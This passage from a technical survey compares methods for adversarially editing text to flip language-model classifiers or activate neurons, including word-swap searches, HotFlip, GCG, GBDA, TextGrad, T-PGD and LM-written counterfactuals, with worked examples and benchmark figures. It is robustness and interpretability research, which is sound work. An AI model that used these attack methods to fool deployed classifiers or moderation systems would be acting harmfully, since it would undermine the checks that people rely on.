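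Both papers credit the word ranking with much of the success. When Jin and colleagues changed randomly chosen words instead, the classifier was still 68.3 percent accurate on short reviews, compared with 11.5 percent under the ranked attack. Yet Yoo and colleagues found that a random order succeeded on 17.6 percent of short reviews, almost the same as ranking by masking, at 17.8 percent. Jin and colleagues allowed the random version no more changed words than the ranked one, while Yoo and colleagues let it work through the whole text. A good ranking therefore seems mainly to reduce the number of edits. On Yelp reviews, the random order changed 8.2 percent of the words, compared with 6.5 percent for the ranked order.

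### How much the search rule matters

The list of permitted replacements can affect success far more than the search method does. In tests by Yoo and colleagues on Yelp reviews, the ranked search's success rose from 33 to 92 percent when replacements came from HowNet, a database that describes words by smaller units of meaning, instead of from nearby embeddings. Particle swarm search reached only 47 percent with the embedding list.

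Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, set out to build a better search and came to doubt that it was needed. Their method, DiscreteZOO, adapts zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates a gradient from outputs alone. With an image, one can change a pixel slightly, query the model again and divide the change in score by the change in the pixel. With text, DiscreteZOO uses neighbouring words instead. Let *e_t* be the embedding of the current word, *N* a sample of its neighbours and *g* the attack's score, such as the fall in the original label's probability. The estimated direction is

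$$v = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{k \in N} \frac{g(k) - g(t)}{\|e_k - e_t\|} \cdot \frac{e_k - e_t}{\|e_k - e_t\|}.$$

Suppose "dull" is at (1, 1), "muted" at (2, 1) and "drab" at (1, 3). In the example above, "muted" lowered the probability of "negative" by 0.34 and "drab" lowered it by 0.06. "Muted" is 1 unit from "dull", so it contributes (0.34, 0). "Drab" is 2 units away, so its drop is halved and it contributes (0, 0.03). The average, (0.17, 0.015), points almost straight towards "muted". DiscreteZOO moves the embedding of "dull" in that direction, switches to the nearest real word and keeps the replacement unless the score gets worse. If one of the sampled neighbours already flips the label, the method stops.

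Berger and colleagues built deliberately crude baselines. One visits the words in random order, draws a single permitted replacement for each and keeps it if the score improves. Another always takes the closest permitted word, and a third always takes the farthest. A fourth, continued random sampling, goes through the text repeatedly until the label flips or the budget runs out. Unlike the other methods, it may change the same word more than once.

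They ran everything under two sets of rules and added a third in an appendix. The strict rules require the same part of speech, a word similarity of at least 0.9 and a BERTScore of at least 0.9. (BERTScore compares two texts word by word, using embeddings that depend on context.) The looser rules lower both thresholds to 0.7. The last setting has no filters at all and allows any of the 50 nearest words. These are the results for short film reviews, with success rates and average queries:

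| Method | Strict | Looser | No filters | Words changed, no filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, *b* = 8 | 21.8%, 175 | 90.2%, 933 | 100%, 2,504 | 8.9% |
| Greedy | 20.6%, 35 | 84.6%, 209 | 100%, 1,112 | 9.2% |
| DiscreteZOO | 20.4%, 33 | 60.5%, 66 | 97.9%, 119 | 17.8% |
| Greedy with word ranking | 17.8%, 30 | 78.2%, 67 | 99.6%, 154 | 16.6% |
| Continued random sampling | 17.3%, 15 | 63.9%, 18 | 98.7%, 16 | 37.5% |
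| Farthest word | 12.3%, 5 | 36.1%, 8 | 78.3%, 11 | 27.1% |
| One random word | 11.5%, 5 | 33.6%, 9 | 68.3%, 12 | 50.6% |
| Closest word | 11.1%, 5 | 27.0%, 9 | 55.5%, 13 | 30.0% |

Nearly everything worked without filters. Under strict rules, continued random sampling was competitive with the searches, whose success rates ranged from 16.8 to 22.0 percent. It was also competitive on SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs, where it reached 18.7 percent and the searches reached 18.3 to 21.2 percent. DiscreteZOO was the best method on SNLI, but only by about a point.

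The strict setting left almost nothing to search, which explains its results. At a similarity of 0.9, the average word in the embedding space has 0.72 neighbours, and even words with at least one neighbour average only 2.6. The other filters remove some of these. DiscreteZOO samples at random, yet its results on film reviews were identical across runs, which suggests that it was already sampling every permitted word.

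Berger and colleagues conclude that the benchmark tasks are too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods, but their results support a narrower conclusion. Under the looser constraints, beam search succeeded on 90 percent of the reviews and random sampling on 64 percent, so a good search method helps a lot when there is a real choice of words. With no filters, random sampling succeeded as often as the searches but changed about four times as many words as greedy or beam search.

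Yoo and colleagues chose a strict similarity threshold of 0.9 because Morris and colleagues had found that people accept substitutions as faithful only at high similarity. If a synonym list averages less than one acceptable replacement per word, the remedy is a better source of candidates.

### Context and rephrasing

Synonym lists don't take the sentence into account, so they include words for the wrong sense, as Chiang found. In an example from Jin and colleagues, TextFooler changed "shows" to "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other". Replacing "wooden" with "oaken" in the six-word review is the same kind of error.

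BERT's suggestions fit the surrounding words better. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) finds that swaps guided by a masked language model are much more readable than gradient-guided ones and still succeed. For sentiment tasks, Li and colleagues use a dictionary to filter out antonyms that BERT suggests, but they admit that antonyms and unrelated words sometimes get through.

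A more serious objection is that single-word swaps can't produce most rephrasings. No series of one-for-one synonym swaps would turn "Most of the jokes simply fell flat" into "hardly anyone laughed", for example. One reply is to have a language model propose larger edits and keep the same search. TREPAT, the method in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, asks a small language model to rephrase a passage, then aligns the result with the original and splits it into separate changes. In a sentence about food prices, one rephrasing changes "rise of" to "surge in", "is resulting in" to "has caused" and "discontent" to "unease". Beam search then tries these changes singly and in combination, keeping the five best texts at each stage, which avoids making all the changes when one is enough. With a limit of 50 queries, TREPAT did better than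 methods that replace single words, especially on long news articles.

Other recent methods test whole rewrites. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 20 to 40 percent within ten queries on recent systems, against at most 3.9 percent for word swaps. The comparison puts the word-swap methods at a disadvantage, because they need confidence scores that these systems don't return and so had to be developed on substitute models. In *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o rewrote texts that GPT-4o also classified, and the attack succeeded on 47 to 97 percent of them, depending on the dataset. A language model checked that each rewrite was similar enough to the original, but Llama 3, when used for this check, gave high scores to some texts that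 a simpler version of the method had cut down to fragments.

Rewriting also moves the text further from the original. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), TextFooler and BERT-Attack changed 8 and 14 percent of the characters in scientific papers, with BERTScores above 0.98. A method that restyles whole sentences changed more than 130 percent, which is possible because insertions count as changes, and had a BERTScore of 0.86.

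### The cost in queries

Query counts grow with the length of the text, even for the searches that use the fewest queries. Against BERT classifiers, TextFooler needed 166 queries for reviews of about 20 words, 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words. Larger searches take longer. Li and colleagues measured 16 seconds per long film review for BERT-Attack, 42 seconds for TextFooler and 43 minutes for a genetic algorithm. A model owner who charges for each query or blocks heavy users can make such searches impractical.

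Ranking takes one query per word before the first swap, so it is an obvious place to reduce queries. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) tests finding the most influential sentence first and then ranking only the words inside it. On long film reviews, this cut the average from 425 queries to 362 against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Success fell from 99 to 98 percent and similarity stayed at 0.91. Against Llama 3, the same approach took 436 to 459 queries instead of 430. Repeatedly halving the text to find each word took more queries than word-by-word ranking on both models. It also changed more words, probably because it sometimes picked the wrong ones.

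If the target model returns only a label, the usual method of ranking words by deleting them one at a time fails, because deleting one word seldom changes the label and there are no probabilities to compare. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a small set of words that preserves the label when the rest of the text changes at random. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" wasn't enough to preserve the label, but keeping "great" and "character" was. The method then replaces those words with near-synonyms. Because it tests words in groups, it can find combinations that a word-by-word ranking would miss. With 100 queries per text, it balanced success against the number of changed words better than seven earlier label-only methods.

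A search can also learn from earlier attempts instead of starting from scratch on each text. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a network to propose replacements for one particular classifier of sentence pairs. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to about 2 percent within 20 queries per text, not counting the queries used in training.

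## The case for following gradients

Without gradients, the only way to find out what a swap does is to test it on the target model. The twelve-word film review allows about 600,000 single swaps, so a search without gradients tries only those on a short list of synonyms. One backward pass through the model estimates the effect of each of the 600,000 swaps in about the time it takes to test a few.

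A complete ranking can also contain tokens that no thesaurus would suggest. Thompson and colleagues studied a neuron in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion weights, that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e." Using gradient-guided search, they found that the misspelling "exmaple" also activates it, as do odd combinations such as "ie example, if". Finding these in a corpus would have meant scanning a lot of text, and some of the combinations may not occur in any corpus.

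The benchmark by Yoo and colleagues compared gradients with word deletion only as ways of ranking which words to edit, and deletion did about as well. It did not test whether gradients help choose the replacements, which came from a fixed list. When the replacement can be any token in the vocabulary, most of the difficulty lies in choosing it.

### The swap rule

HotFlip, the 2017 method by Ebrahimi and colleagues, ranks swaps with a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function by a straight line that touches it at one point. Let *e*_old be the embedding of the current token, *e*_new the embedding of a candidate and *g* the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Near *e*_old,

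$$L(e_{\text{new}}) \approx L(e_{\text{old}}) + g \cdot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}),$$

so the estimated change in loss is

$$\Delta L \approx g \cdot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}).$$

Suppose embeddings have two dimensions, the old token is at (1, 0), and the gradient of the loss there is (2, −1). A lower loss is better.

| Candidate | New minus old | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
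| (0.8, 0.3) | (−0.2, 0.3) | 2 × (−0.2) − 1 × 0.3 = −0.7 |
| (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) | 2 × (−2) − 1 × 1 = −5 |
| (−2, 2) | (−3, 2) | 2 × (−3) − 1 × 2 = −8 |

The rule picks the third candidate. This is also the one farthest from the old token, where a straight-line estimate is least dependable.

The gradient is the same for every candidate at a position, so multiplying it by the embedding table scores the entire vocabulary. Ebrahimi and colleagues write the rule in an equivalent form, taking the gradient with respect to the one-hot vectors and subtracting the old token's entry from the new token's.

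To make several changes, HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each swap and keeps the best partial edits in a beam. For *r* swaps and a beam of *b* texts, it needs about *br* forward passes and as many backward passes. Exact scoring would need *br* forward passes for each possible swap. For three swaps in the film review with a beam of ten texts, HotFlip needs about 30 passes of each kind, while exact scoring would need about 18 million forward passes.

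HotFlip worked best at changing single letters, the task it was designed for. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one news item made a classifier that reads text letter by letter switch its label from "world" to "science and technology" with 95 percent confidence. When it could change up to 10 percent of the letters, HotFlip fooled this classifier on more than 90 percent of items, even when an attack counted only if the wrong label had 90 percent confidence. People still understood the altered items, and their median accuracy at naming the topic fell only from 87.5 to 85.7 percent.

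Fooling the classifier by replacing whole words was much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues required replacements to have the same part of speech and an embedding similarity above 0.8, and they did not replace function words. With these filters, one or two swaps changed the classifier's label for only 41 film-review sentences, 2 percent of those it had labelled correctly. The filters probably explain most of the difficulty, since strict filters also left the gradient-free searches with few replacements to choose from.

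The estimates may also be to blame. In *TEXTGRAD*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) ran HotFlip against BERT on film-review sentences. It flipped 56 percent of the labels, compared with 83 percent for TextFooler. Against RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the rates were 23 and 69 percent. HotFlip did worse even though it had access to the weights and TextFooler, a black-box search, did not. One likely reason is that HotFlip chooses each swap by its estimated effect, whereas TextFooler tries the replacements on the target model.

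### Greedy coordinate gradient

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) combines the two by using the gradient to shortlist candidates and then testing a sample of them on the model. Researchers developed it in 2023 for adversarial prompts, but it can raise or lower any number that has a gradient with respect to the input. The following procedure searches for a text that activates one neuron as strongly as possible, using the settings from Thompson and colleagues' extended version of GCG.

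1. Start with twelve random tokens.
2. Run the text through the model and take the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to every vocabulary entry at every position.
3. At each position, shortlist the 512 tokens with the most promising gradients.
4. Create 32 candidates. For each one, pick a position at random and swap in a random token from its shortlist.
5. Run all 32 through the model and keep the one with the highest activation.
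6. Go back to step 2, and stop after 300 rounds.

The shortlists hold 12 × 512 = 6,144 swaps, about one percent of all possible swaps. Over the whole run, the model processes 300 × 32 = 9,600 candidates. To test every possible swap in every round, it would have to process 180 million.

GCG can tolerate a poor gradient estimate because it uses the estimate only to shortlist tokens, then chooses between the resulting texts with forward passes. A bad token takes up one of the 32 places on the shortlist, but the forward pass shows that it is bad. Leaving out a good token is a more serious error, because a token outside the shortlist can't be selected in that round. A longer shortlist reduces this risk but contains more poor candidates. Thompson and colleagues found that a shortlist of 32 tokens, which they use in their adversarial work, seemed to converge faster than one of 512 but gave much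 less fluent text.

This procedure doesn't reward fluency, and GCG usually returns gibberish. Cardoso and colleagues describe its output as a mixture of languages, scripts, punctuation and fragments of words. Thompson and colleagues' EPO adds a fluency term to GCG, but when that term had little weight, EPO still produced "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent". This text activated the target neuron strongly, at 6.71, but had a perplexity of about 157,000.

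The search also finds trivial solutions. When the aim was to make "dog" the most likely next word, it often just repeated "dog" several times, so Thompson and colleagues had to reject every candidate that contained the word.

Because GCG changes one token at a time, it often gets stuck in local optima, and where it ends up depends partly on chance. Cardoso and colleagues ran it on 50 SAE latents, most of them hard to activate, with three runs from each of two starting texts. Runs from the same starting text typically reached activations 0.20 apart, on a scale where 1 is the latent's highest activation in a corpus. Starting from text written by a language model led to a higher activation than starting from random tokens in 62 percent of comparisons. A single run of GCG is therefore a poor measure of how strongly a latent can be activated. Cardoso and colleagues normally optimise six texts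 in parallel and report the best.

### Blending tokens

Other methods make the input continuous, so that ordinary gradient descent works as it does on images. They give every token in the vocabulary a weight at each position and feed the network the weighted average of the embeddings. In the two-dimensional example, an equal blend of the old token (1, 0) and the candidate (−1, 1) is the point (0, 0.5). The weights can change by tiny amounts and at every position at once. In principle, a method can therefore move from "fell flat" to "hit home" by raising the weights of both new words together, without passing through "hit flat".

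Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, compared several versions of this idea on a small model trained on image captions. Optimising the embeddings directly produced vectors that resembled no word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the nearest one. Optimising unrestricted weights can make them very large or negative. A softmax keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to 1, but it may still spread them over many tokens. All three versions did worse than searching the captions for the five-word phrase that activated a neuron most. A fourth version, the Gumbel-softmax, did better than this search.

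The Gumbel-softmax adds random noise to the scores before turning them into weights. If Θ*ᵢⱼ* is the score of token *j* at position *i*, the token's weight is

$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_{v} \exp\big((\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T\big)}.$$

Here *g* is noise from the Gumbel distribution, drawn afresh each time, and *T* is the temperature. With this kind of noise, each token comes out on top exactly as often as its softmax probability says it should. A sample therefore behaves like a random draw of one token, but it is still a smooth function of the scores, so it has a gradient. The temperature sets how closely the sample resembles a single token. Take three tokens whose scores after adding noise are 2, 1 and 0:

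| Temperature | Weights |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 |

Poerner and colleagues started with a high temperature and lowered it slowly (annealing), so that the search could explore blends of words before settling on individual ones. For a neuron that predicts the word "race", the phrase in the captions with the highest activation was "finish line at a horse", at 9.45. The optimised phrase, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", reached 13.32. It isn't English, but it shows that the neuron also responds to motorcycle racing, which the captions had not revealed.

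### GBDA

In 2021, Guo and colleagues applied the Gumbel-softmax to large language models in a method called GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack). GBDA optimises a distribution over texts, described by a matrix Θ of scores with one row per position and one column per vocabulary entry. At each position, the original token starts with a score of 12 or 15 and every other token with 0. In a vocabulary of 50,000, this gives the original token a probability of about 0.76 or 0.98, so the search begins close to the original text.

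Each of the 100 optimisation steps draws ten blended texts and adjusts Θ to reduce the average of

$$\ell_{\text{margin}}(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL}(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\big(1 - R_{\text{BERT}}(x, \tilde{\pi})\big).$$

The first term is the margin loss, which any wrong label can satisfy here, and NLL is the text's total negative log-likelihood. For a position that is 70 percent "brisk" and 30 percent "slow", NLL averages the two words' negative log-probabilities using those weights. The last term measures closeness by BERTScore, which matches each token of the original with the most similar token in the new text and averages the similarities, giving rarer tokens more weight. All three terms are differentiable, so a single gradient balances success, fluency and closeness. The gradient-free searches use fluency and closeness mostly as filters, which reject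 candidates without showing how to improve them.

GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News, a collection of news items on four topics, from 95.1 to 2.5 percent, and the altered texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the originals. On long film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.0 to 3.0 percent, with a similarity of 0.92. GBDA took about 20 seconds per text, which Guo and colleagues say is comparable to BERT-Attack.

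The fluency term visibly changed GBDA's output. One news item begins "Turkey a step closer to Brussels" and reports that the European Commission is about to approve accession talks. Without the term, GBDA wrote "Turkey a step closer to Uber Thecom Commission". With it, the Commission became "The eurozone Union" and the talks were with Barcelona instead of Turkey. The second version reads more like a news report but describes a different event.

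The published examples also include edits that may have changed the correct answer. In one, a classifier judged whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. The first sentence states that pesticide levels should not exceed official values where these are available, and the second originally stated that "no" value exists for pesticides in water. GBDA changed "no" to "varying", and the classifier switched from contradiction to entailment. After the edit, the sentences no longer contradict each other, so the new answer may be largely right. There could be many such cases even with an average similarity of 0.82.

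When Hou and colleagues tested GBDA on AG News, it flipped 70 percent of BERT's labels, whereas Guo and colleagues' figures imply about 97 percent. The difference probably has much to do with Hou and colleagues' rule that the methods they compared could change at most a quarter of the words.

GBDA also has practical limits. It can replace tokens but can't insert or delete them. Its matrix has 600,000 entries for a twelve-token review and more than ten million for a text of 215 tokens, although most edits change only a few words. The language model that scores fluency must use the same vocabulary as the target model, so Guo and colleagues had to train one for BERT. Finally, the chosen tokens may change when they are written out as text and tokenized again. For example, "jui" and "cy" spell "juicy", which is retokenized as "juic" and "y". This affected about 2 percent of tokens and rarely spoiled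 the result.

### The rounding gap

When a method finally replaces its blends with real tokens, the loss can jump. This jump is the rounding gap.

The two-dimensional example shows how much rounding can raise the loss. Suppose the loss is the squared distance from the point (0, 0.5), whose gradient at the old token is (2, −1). The equal blend of (1, 0) and (−1, 1) lies exactly on that point, so its loss is 0, the minimum. Rounding to either token raises the loss to 1.25, its starting value. The best real token, (0.8, 0.3), has a loss of 0.68, but rounding can't select it because it has no weight in the blend.

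In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler applied the Gumbel-softmax to neurons in BERT. Early in a run, the blends of tokens activated the neuron strongly, while the highest-weighted real tokens did not. The two activations converged as the temperature fell, but often at a disappointing level. Every run started from one of the ten sentences in a corpus that activated the neuron most, and many runs ended with a lower activation than they started with. In one case, a test of the whole vocabulary confirmed that "hands" was the best word for the gap, but annealing had reduced its weight to almost nothing. The search had to choose among the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much.

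GBDA deals with the gap by drawing real texts from the final distribution after the optimisation and testing each one on the target model, until one succeeds or it has drawn 100. The published accuracies include this stage, so they depend partly on trial and error.

Tasks with a known right answer allow more direct measurements. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried to reconstruct ten-token texts from GPT-2's last-layer hidden states. For each position, they optimised a free embedding until it reproduced the hidden state, then tested the nearest real tokens in order of distance. Some embeddings fitted well but still led to the wrong token, most often when the right one was a common function word with many close neighbours in embedding space.

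With 1,000 optimisation steps and up to 2,000 tokens to test, this method recovered 66.9 percent of the texts completely. Doubling the steps and testing up to 10,000 tokens raised the figure to 97.5 percent. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the gain to the wider choice of tokens, but in a separate experiment, doubling the steps alone raised the rate to about 84 percent. The higher limit also lets the method test up to a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary at the hardest positions, which brings it closer to exhaustive search. An earlier algorithm, which rounds to a real token and tests it at every step, recovered all of the texts and was at least 27 times faster.

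*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) introduces SODA, a method that reconstructs a text from a model's output probabilities and also checks real tokens throughout. SODA uses softmax blends without Gumbel noise, but after each step it rounds the blend to real tokens and stops if they reproduce the output. If the search stalls, it restarts from new random scores. On random texts of one to ten tokens, it recovered 79.5 percent exactly, about four times as many as the next-best method. The comparison included GCG, which had a similar limit on computing time.

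SODA's result shows that blending can beat swapping one token at a time, but the task suits blending unusually well because there is one correct text, the loss reaches zero there, and fluency hardly matters. Even so, success fell from 100 percent for three tokens to 14 percent for ten. Skapars and colleagues note that GCG had done better than GBDA on another task, finding hidden triggers in tampered models.

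The gap matters only to those who need readable text. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses blends with plain softmax weights to calculate how two models respond to small changes in the input, so it does not need to round them to tokens.

### TextGrad and textual projected gradient descent

Hou and colleagues' TextGrad narrows the gap by computing its gradients on real texts. A masked language model first proposes a few candidates for each position. TextGrad then optimises two sets of probabilities, one for whether to change each position and one for which candidate to put there. At every step it draws 20 real texts from these probabilities, averages their gradients and adjusts the probabilities. It then projects the probabilities back into the permitted range, which keeps the expected number of changes to at most a quarter of the positions. Once the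 label flips, the loss for the label is zero and only the fluency penalty affects the updates.

These results are against BERT, with perplexity measured by a version of GPT-2. The second row shows a black-box search that proposes candidates using TextGrad's method, and BBA is another black-box search.

| Method | Film-review sentences: success, perplexity | News items: success, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
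| TextFooler | 82.8%, 431 | 59.4%, 487 |
| Greedy search, TextGrad's candidates | 87.8%, 428 | 60.4%, 524 |
| BBA | 86.0%, 421 | 74.7%, 147 |
| HotFlip | 56.1%, 278 | 49.3%, 398 |
| GBDA | 85.7%, 314 | 70.3%, 457 |
| TextGrad | 93.5%, 266 | 74.5%, 303 |

The comparison with greedy search is the most informative, because both methods choose from the same kind of candidates. TextGrad's success rate was 6 points higher on film reviews and 14 points higher on news, with much lower perplexity. Gradients seem to help choose a combination of swaps, although the lower perplexity is partly due to the fluency penalty, which the greedy search lacks. But gradients aren't indispensable, since BBA succeeded as often as TextGrad on news items and its texts had half the perplexity. On film reviews, TextGrad took 3.7 seconds per text, compared with 11.4 for GBDA and 1.0 for TextFooler.

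Textual projected gradient descent (T-PGD), introduced by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, applies the standard attack on images to the embeddings of a BERT model. It adds a small disturbance to the embeddings and refines it with repeated gradient steps. To turn the result back into text, T-PGD passes the disturbed embeddings through several layers of the model and uses BERT's output layer for filling in hidden words to choose a word at each position, rather than picking the nearest token. Because this layer was trained to predict words in context, its choices tend to suit the sentence.

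One small gradient step seldom changes any word. T-PGD therefore continues from the perturbed embeddings instead of returning to those of real tokens, so the steps add up until a word changes. An extra loss term favors perturbations from which the output layer can still reconstruct the original sentence.

On film-review sentences, T-PGD flipped 97 percent of BERT's labels with an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 90 percent and 0.81 for BERT-Attack. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with random changes to the embeddings, matched in average size and spread, success fell to 47 percent and similarity to 0.79. This is good evidence that the direction of the gradient matters. Removing the reconstruction term raised success to 100 percent, but similarity fell to 0.79 and the increase in perplexity more than doubled.

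Human judges rated T-PGD's sentences less favorably than the automatic measures suggest. They gave the correct sentiment label to 92 percent of the original sentences, 68 percent of T-PGD's versions and 48 percent of BERT-Attack's, so roughly a quarter of T-PGD's edits seem to have changed or obscured the sentiment. For grammar and fluency, the judges gave the originals 4.63 out of 5, T-PGD 3.52 and BERT-Attack 3.41.

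### Gradients from a substitute model

All these methods need a model's weights, but when the target is a classifier, another model's weights will often do. Guo and colleagues optimised GBDA's distribution on GPT-2 and then tried up to 1,000 samples from it on BERT, using only BERT's labels. BERT's accuracy on AG News fell to 8.8 percent after an average of 107 queries. BERT-Attack, which also needs confidence scores, lowered it to 10.6 percent after 213. The GBDA texts had a similarity to the originals of only 0.69, compared with 0.82 when GBDA used BERT's own gradients.

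T-PGD is designed to take its gradients from a substitute model. With a local BERT model as the substitute, it flipped 97 percent of XLNet's labels on film-review sentences, even though XLNet has a different architecture. The substitute can also be trained on different data from the target. When Yuan and colleagues trained it on Amazon product reviews, T-PGD still had a 96 percent success rate against a BERT classifier of film reviews. But against XLNet it used 211 queries per text, about twice as many as TextFooler.

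Cardoso and colleagues point out that substitute models don't work for neurons and SAE latents, because each model has its own. But reading an activation requires access to the model's internals, so anyone who can measure the target can usually compute its gradient too.

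## The case for letting a language model write the edit

Gradient methods search for tokens that change the target model's prediction, and then need a penalty to keep the text readable. A language model writes fluent text without one. It can also change several words together. For example, once it has written "the jokes simply hit", it will probably continue with "home" rather than "flat". It needs no gradients from the target model and often no confidence scores, so the target can be a black box.

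People can write such edits too, but slowly. The survey by Wang and colleagues cites an estimate that writing and checking one counterfactual takes four to five minutes and costs about 80 cents.

### Prompting with the text and the wanted label

The simplest method is a single prompt with the original text, the target label and an instruction to change as little as possible. Some prompts add a few worked examples.

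Other prompts split the task into two steps. In *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (2023), the model first separates the causal words, which carry the label, from the context words. It then replaces only the causal words to fit the new label. In the film review, the causal words are probably "slow" and "fell flat", so the second step is to complete "The film is ___ and most of the jokes simply ___" as a positive review. *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) uses a similar prompt for the second step. The model receives a review with masked words and is told to replace them so that the overall sentiment is positive and the sentence flows. Gaps have a practical advantage over a request for small changes, because a program can check that the text outside them is unchanged.

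The first step, naming the important words, is the weaker one because a language model names words that would matter to a reader, and the target model may rely on others. This may be why Kalyvas and colleagues' Qwen model flipped fewer labels when it had to name the words first.

### Training a model to fill the gaps

A much smaller model can write the edits if it is trained on suitable examples. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) trained GPT-2 on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. Each training example contains the original sentence, a control code that names the type of change (such as "negation", "insert" or "delete"), the new sentence with blanks in it, and then the words that fill the blanks. For example, given "It is great for kids", the code "negation" and "It is ___ great for ___", the model might fill the blanks with "not" and "children". GPT-2 writes from left to right,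 but the sentence with blanks comes before the fillers, so the model can use the words on both sides of each blank. Users can supply the code and the blanks themselves or let Polyjuice choose them.

The training kept Polyjuice's sentences close to the originals, with an average edit distance of 0.25 as a share of length, compared with 0.70 for GPT-2 without the training. RoBERTa, which could only substitute words, stayed closer, at 0.14, but its edits were less varied. Some combinations of codes and blanks produced nonsense, so Wu and colleagues discarded any sentence whose log-probability under GPT-2 fell more than 10 points below the original's. Crowdworkers thought a native speaker had probably written 76 to 86 percent of the results, depending on the task.

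Polyjuice doesn't aim at a particular label. When crowdworkers labelled its output, 40 to 63 percent of the sentences had kept the original label. Explaining a particular classifier therefore requires generating many edits and selecting those that change its prediction most. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, points out that the classifier is then used only to filter the edits, not to write them. Prompting a larger model may work as well without special training. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) reports that one prompting method, FIZLE, sometimes beats Polyjuice on validity and on how few words it changes.

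Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *CREST*, built the wanted label into the infilling. CREST has two parts:

1. The masker is a network that learns to classify a text from a limited share of its words, such as 30 percent. The words it selects are the ones CREST removes.
2. The editor is a small version of T5, a language model that can fill gaps of several words. In training, it receives a text with gaps and the text's true label, and learns to restore the missing words. When it writes a counterfactual, it receives the opposite label instead.

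The missing words are the ones that reveal the label, so the label helps the editor predict them during training. Reversing the label therefore changes what the editor writes. The table gives results on film reviews. Validity is the share of edits to which a separate classifier assigns the intended label. Polyjuice has no intended label, so any flip seems to count.

| Writer | Validity | Perplexity | Edit distance |
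|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.4% | 72.9 | 0.14 |
| Polyjuice | 36.7% | 68.6 | 0.45 |
| CREST, 30% masked | 75.8% | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| CREST, 50% masked | 93.2% | 50.7 | 0.66 |

With half the words masked, CREST's edits flip as many labels as human edits do, but their edit distance from the originals is almost five times as large. CREST's low perplexity may not be a merit, since it is below that of the original reviews (66.5), perhaps because the editor replaces particular details with predictable phrases. Two people who rated 50 reviews found the human edits more valid and more natural than CREST's, and they rated CREST's edits better than those of MiCE, which uses gradients to choose the mask.

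Treviso and colleagues also tested each CREST edit on the masker's classifier and kept only those that passed. With 30 percent of the words masked, this raised validity from 75.8 to 86.4 percent but left some reviews without an edit.

### Beam search over likely next tokens

The target model can play a larger part if it scores the text while the language model is still writing. BEAST, a beam search that researchers first developed for adversarial prompts, does this with forward passes alone. Cardoso and colleagues used it to find texts that activate SAE latents:

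1. Keep a beam of 128 partial texts.
2. For each one, draw 32 tokens from those that the model considers likely to come next, and append each to a copy of the text. This gives 128 × 32 = 4,096 candidates.
3. Measure the latent's activation on every candidate and keep the best 128.
4. Repeat until the texts are ten tokens long.

The same model proposes the tokens and contains the latent, so one forward pass gives both the activation and the next-token probabilities. Each token was a plausible continuation when the model drew it, but choosing the highest activations at each step can still favour odd combinations.

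Although beam search computes no gradients, it found a higher activation than GCG for 44 percent of 486 latents. GCG did better in the model's early layers, and beam search did slightly better in the last ones.

BEAST's weakness is that it can only append tokens. The experiment measured activation at the last token, which changes each time the text grows. If a latent responds only to the word "foo", the search will tend to produce "foo foo foo", even though a single "foo" after a more suitable beginning might be better. Cardoso and colleagues' own method therefore also inserts tokens in the middle. Editing poses another difficulty, because BEAST writes a new text and nothing keeps it close to an existing one.

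### Reusing the randomness of the original

One way to keep an edit close to the original is to reuse the original's random draws. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a random draw then selects one. If the prompt changes but the draws stay the same, many of the tokens should stay the same too.

The Gumbel-max trick separates the two, using the same noise as the Gumbel-softmax. For each token *v* in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a number *u* between 0 and 1, turns it into Gumbel noise, adds the token's log-probability and picks the highest total:

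$$g_v = -\ln(-\ln u_v), \qquad \text{token} = \arg\max_v \,(\ln p_v + g_v).$$

This is ordinary sampling with the randomness stored in a list of numbers.

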